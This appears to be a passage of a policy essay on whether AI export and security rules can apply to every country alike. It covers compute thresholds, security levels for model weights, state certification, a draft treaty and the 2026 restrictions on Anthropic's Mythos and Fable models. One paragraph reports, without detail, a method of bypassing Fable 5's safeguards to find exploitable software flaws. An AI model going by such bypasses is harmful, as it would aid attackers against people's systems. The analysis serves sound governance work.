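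Joining the partnership has not so far consistently brought favourable treatment under US chip rules. Singapore and Israel both signed the partnership's declaration at its launch, yet eleven months later BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk and left Israel out of the places whose chip designers can be authorised. Singapore has joined the partnership but needs licences for the chips, which is roughly the reverse of India's position in nuclear trade, where it can buy reactors but cannot join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

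## Could AI rules on hazard and security apply to every country alike?

The November 2026 chip rule relies partly on named countries, but governments and researchers have also written AI rules that name none. Their criteria are the computing power used to train a model, how hard a data centre would be to steal from, or how well a state supervises its own companies. Such rules can apply to most countries alike, but they are harder to apply to governments that might steal the technology themselves and to powerful states that expect to judge everyone else.

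### Assessing the model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full speed would reach that total in about 12 days. Developers of such models have the same duties whatever country they are based in. They must notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

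The EU can enforce these duties because developers want to sell in its market. The Act covers models placed on the EU market and cases where people in the EU use a system's output, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer blocked in Europe but that someone used elsewhere to hack European software.

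*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A numerical threshold leaves officials less room to apply the definition to a rival's model but not to an ally's.

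Training computation is only a rough sign of danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but they argue that no one can confidently predict this before training. Better algorithms also produce more capable models from the same computation, so the models exempted by a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

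The AI Act also does only part of what an export control regime has to do. A Malaysian developer that complies with the Act can sell a model in Europe, but compliance does not entitle it to the American chips it needs for training. Whoever supplies chips or weights still has to decide whether a particular buyer can keep them safe.

### Assessing the data centre

Most later work on protecting model weights builds on a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a system holding weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop.

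| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

A country-neutral rule could combine these levels with a threshold for models and require more secure data centres for more dangerous models. The levels don't depend on where a data centre is or who owns it.

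The highest level, SL5, is still largely a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March, sets out 43 controls for the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff. It aims to make SL5 protection against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion possible by 2028 or 2029. It is based on a public catalogue of controls from NIST, the US standards institute, and on US rules for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence.

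Work on SL5 has been mainly American. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, wrote that the task force she co-led aimed to give American AI laboratories the option of deploying SL5 within three years. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that the market will not provide enough security, because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind competitors if they alone spend heavily on security. That reasoning applies in any country with competing AI companies.

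A standard written in the United States can still be fair to other countries, because a Malaysian operator can download the NIST catalogue and install the same locks and network equipment as an American one. But other measures depend on government support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends helping AI companies obtain facility clearances through a Pentagon agency. A Malaysian operator would need its own government to offer an equivalent and the United States to recognise it.

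Official standards for AI data centres are less developed. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends adapting existing NIST controls until someone writes a standard specific to AI. NIST has drafted a document on the subject that is voluntary for companies. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects it to have wide effects anyway, because regulators have often incorporated NIST publications into their requirements.

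The United States also applied security conditions to foreign data centres through its validated end user programme. But *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as it stood in August 2026, required data centres to be outside Macau and the arms-embargoed states, so one in China would have been ineligible however secure it was.

### The same standard in four countries

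Suppose an American company wants to store the weights of a powerful closed model in the United States, France, Malaysia and China. It secures all four sites to SL4, a level that is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies.

| | United States | France | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and network | Same test | Same test | Same test | Same test |
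| Government records for staff checks | US agencies | French agencies | Malaysian agencies | Chinese agencies |
| Can the host government seize the weights? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the host a likely thief of this model? | Not usually a concern for a US owner | Less likely | Less likely | Yes |
| Probable result | Pass | Pass with assurances from France | Pass with assurances from Malaysia | Fail |

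A common standard works best for the first row. Guards, dedicated machines and limits on outgoing data work the same way in Malaysia as in the United States, so an auditor could pass a Malaysian site with good security and fail an American site without it.

Staff vetting is harder to apply evenly. *AI Security Priorities* recommends looking at finances, criminal history, substance use, employment, social media and "foreign contacts and preferences". An American investigator would count a French engineer's friends in the French civil service as foreign contacts, but a French investigator would not. The rule could instead cover undisclosed ties to any intelligence service, including the host country's. But an investigator would need government records to check for such ties, and in China the agency holding the records might be the one with the ties.

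The SL5 standard leaves open whether companies can vet staff well enough without government help. American companies may get that help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. A Malaysian company would have to rely on its own government or let American officials investigate its employees.

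Companies will depend more on the people they hire as security work moves beyond model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the techniques that developers use to improve their models and identifies 44 ways to steal those techniques. Someone can pass on a technique in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen, and locks and network limits offer little protection against that.

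All four governments can compel companies on their territory to hand over property in some circumstances. Scher and colleagues note that the United States could take private AI chips through eminent domain if it paid compensation. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support national intelligence work. France and Malaysia can also requisition property in an emergency. If a standard excluded every country whose government could seize model weights, no country would be eligible to store them.

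A more useful condition would depend on what the government had promised and what it would gain by breaking the promise. France or Malaysia could promise not to seize the weights and to let the owner appeal to an outside tribunal. The owner could also keep the encryption keys in another country, so that officials who seized the machines would get only encrypted data. This protection is incomplete because the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controlled the building might eventually extract them.

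An American company's data centre in China would have to be secure against the government that polices it, and better fences and cameras cannot achieve that. A Chinese company storing its best model in the United States would have the same problem with American intelligence agencies, and a French company might distrust both governments.

One rule could cover all these cases by barring owners from storing a model's weights in any country whose government is likely to steal them, unless independent inspectors can verify that the government has no access. The rule would be worded the same for every country, and it would keep American weights out of China and Chinese weights out of the United States. However, someone would have to decide which governments are likely to steal weights, and the United States would probably not accept a procedure that could name it as one of them.

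A common standard would change Malaysia's position more than China's. Under the 2025 tiers, a Malaysian company faced a presumption of denial however well it protected model weights, but with a common standard it could gain access by securing its building and obtaining assurances from its government.

### Certifying the state

The example suggests that some judgement of governments is unavoidable. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed giving that judgement to a new International AI Organization. It would certify states rather than companies, in three steps:

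1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
2. It checks whether a state has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Certified states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to export chips or models to them.

In one version, a certified state would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, companies using more than a set amount of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

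The proposal borrows from aviation and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also checks whether countries' laws work in practice and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. These lists are based on a test, and a country can leave them by improving its controls.

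Certification could also require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. This requirement would make refusing trade with uncertified states the default, and a government would have to change its law to trade with them. Trager and colleagues warn that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

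Some proposals for AI governance would reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, alongside seats for other states. The IAEA has a similar rule for nuclear technology. A country could therefore gain a seat by developing its industry, whereas the NPT's 1967 cutoff prevents any more countries from becoming recognised nuclear-weapon states.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could build a dangerous military system outside the rules. Certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations. Malaysia, for example, could be certified and still have to wait for a US decision.

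### Terms for joining an AI treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States drafted a much stricter agreement in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building AI that could defeat humanity until researchers know how to control it. Under their draft, only parties to the agreement could own or operate AI chips that might lead to such a system if left unsupervised.

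The limits would be the same for every party:

- No one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, except under specific exemptions.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last limit would affect many universities and small companies. The training limit would also affect the leading countries. The draft estimates that China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are well above the cap, so neither model could be trained again from scratch under the treaty.

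Countries would not have equal power over how the rules are applied, though. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Training above the lower threshold would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A laboratory in Brazil would need both governments' agreement to train a fairly modest model, while Brazil would have no similar power over laboratories in California or Beijing.

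All parties to the treaty would face the same limits and help monitor chips, but it names only the United States and China to the council that governs it. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power over AI lies, and think the two countries would not join an agreement that ignored their interests. The council could admit other countries, but its membership would depend on negotiation.

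The draft suggests a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which many governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not in the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. It could declare itself bound by an AI treaty in the same way. Access would then depend on accepting the controls, even for governments that could not formally join.

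A treaty also needs terms for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws on the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals. START ran for 15 years and allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States and Russia extended a later treaty, New START, by five years when it was due to expire. Russia then suspended its participation, accusing the United States of breaking the terms.

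An equal right to leave an AI treaty would benefit some members more than others. A state with a million chips could resume training soon after withdrawing, while one with a thousand could do little. Scher and colleagues' proposal would partly address this by concentrating chips in monitored facilities, where other parties could see a violation early and disable the chips if necessary.

### Objections and replies

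People have several good reasons to doubt that neutral rules would be neutral in practice. Each objection has a possible response, and governments have tried most of these responses in other fields.

| Objection | Reply | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only rich states can comply | Funding and shared facilities | Technical help in aviation; only proposals for securing AI |
| The judge is a competitor | Independent assessors | Yes, for nuclear material and aviation |
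| Passing may not bring access | Automatic entitlement | Yes, for flight crew licences; partly in US export controls |
| Members exempt themselves | Equal duties | Yes, for chemical weapons |
| Intelligence cannot be published | Reasoned review | Yes, for people on a UN sanctions list |

Security has large fixed costs, which weigh most on small sites. Suppose that protecting a data centre costs $100 million whatever its size. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, that would add about 3% to the cost of 100,000 chips, but for 1,000 chips it would be more than three times the cost of the chips. Even a standard that applied to every country alike could therefore exclude most African operators.

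Trager and colleagues propose that the international organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that cannot afford a regulator. ICAO has done something comparable. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. Several poorer countries could also share one secure data centre, which would spread the cost but leave them all dependent on the host government.

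Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his independent inspectors to those who check lifts, because fewer people would be reassured by a notice that the owner had inspected the lift himself. But outside inspectors could learn valuable secrets from a leading AI laboratory, so Trager and colleagues would leave the most advanced companies to their own national regulators. States without such regulators could ask international staff to do the work. Powerful countries would largely supervise themselves, subject to an outside check of their systems.

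Independent assessment also does not stop a powerful state from running its own assessments. The United States has its own programme for assessing foreign aviation authorities, alongside ICAO's audits. It could do the same with AI data centres, which would make the international certificate much less valuable.

**Automatic access.** Under China's aviation law, a foreign flight crew licence is entitled to recognition if the issuing country's requirements were at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, whether or not that country is a diplomatic partner. The 2024 US exception for equivalent export controls was similar, but exporters could use it for a country only after American officials had added that country to a table.

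Governments can grant entitlements more easily when they can withdraw them quickly. Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai, but recovering 50,000 chips or a copied set of weights would be much harder. Governments might therefore accept a weaker rule that gave qualified buyers a presumption of approval and officials a deadline to show why a particular sale was dangerous.

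The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the same one-tonne limit on the most dangerous chemicals. Existing AI rules apply less equally because they leave out military systems. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal. The exclusion is practical, since governments would resist outside inspection of their armed forces, but the states with the strongest militaries could then keep their most dangerous AI outside the rules they apply to others. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cover military development, but no government has adopted it.

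A government may have secret intelligence that a well-secured data centre works for a foreign army, and publishing that intelligence could expose an agent. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes that developers whose models the US government restricts should receive a written explanation with narrow redactions, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. A country on a diversion list could reasonably ask for the same procedure.

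The UN Security Council already has a review of this kind for people and organisations on its sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. An independent ombudsperson examines requests for removal and can see confidential material if states agree to share it. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it is removed unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. This largely reverses the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule, under which one government can keep a candidate out. A similar review would be harder to create for states than it was for individuals, because governments rarely let an outsider review their choice of partners.

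### What governments say they want

China has argued against selective controls for years. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution urged states not to keep restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI.

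In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted another Chinese-led resolution, this time without a vote. It called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. Neither resolution is binding, and the second was easier to accept because its requests were general and did not challenge particular export controls. China objects to American controls on AI chips but itself restricts exports of rare earths, and it has used the consensus rule to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

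In July 2025, leaders of the BRICS group of large developing economies, then chaired by Brazil, issued a statement on AI governance. They wanted the UN at the centre of global rules and fair access to the technology for developing countries. African governments put more weight on resources. A declaration adopted in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, including computing infrastructure. A fund might help many African countries more than a neutral export rule would, because a country that cannot afford a data centre gains little from permission to buy chips.

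India has been more pragmatic and negotiated for particular products. In July 2026 its top technology official, S. Krishnan, said the government was talking to American authorities and Anthropic about access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that US export restrictions were a major obstacle. India's cyber emergency team was meanwhile testing substitutes with about 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. India took a similar approach to nuclear trade, obtaining its own exemption without waiting for a general rule.

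### Who received the restricted models of 2026

Mythos also shows how a company chooses among countries when it controls access itself. Anthropic judged the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because its skill at finding software flaws can also help attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that the company planned to add British financial institutions later that month.

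On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two conditions. The first is that a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic. For most of those chosen, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The second is that the organisation met Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The conditions concern hazard and security, and neither refers to nationality. Anthropic had worked with the US government before the expansion.

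Citing the Financial Times, Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The US had put twelve of these in the first tier of its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the other two, India and Switzerland, in the middle tier.

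Much of this overlap has an innocent explanation, which is that companies whose software or services matter worldwide are concentrated in rich countries. The recipients included the chipmaker Samsung and the payments network Swift. But some organisations elsewhere should also meet the threshold of 100 million people. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria each have well over 100 million inhabitants, so an attack on a national payment system or power grid there could harm that many people. None of the three is on the published list, but the list is incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further geographically.

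On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because the order was based on nationality, it covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

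The US government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5, which could have let users find software flaws to attack. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Restricting access by citizenship was poorly suited to this danger, because an American criminal could use the same method. Officials reportedly also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). That was a better reason to examine who was using the model, but it did not justify excluding every foreigner.

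Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. In late June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations and that the commerce secretary called them "trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security notes that the settlement applied only to these two models, so it established no general test that other models or foreign users could meet.

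OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement. It delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners whose details it had shared with officials, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In both cases, the American government influenced who could use a model before any published eligibility criteria existed.

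The shutdown also showed how easily some customers could switch suppliers. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that one AI company moved all its Claude traffic to China's DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Some of these customers may just have wanted cheaper models. But any country can use an open model without applying to Washington or Anthropic, so a security test for closed models will attract applicants only while closed models are clearly better.

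By November Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model to verified government users. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through an Amazon cloud service for US government work. Verification assesses the user and the task, which fits the hazard better than citizenship does. A security team in the Indian or Brazilian government could do the same defensive work, but this programme was open only to American public bodies.
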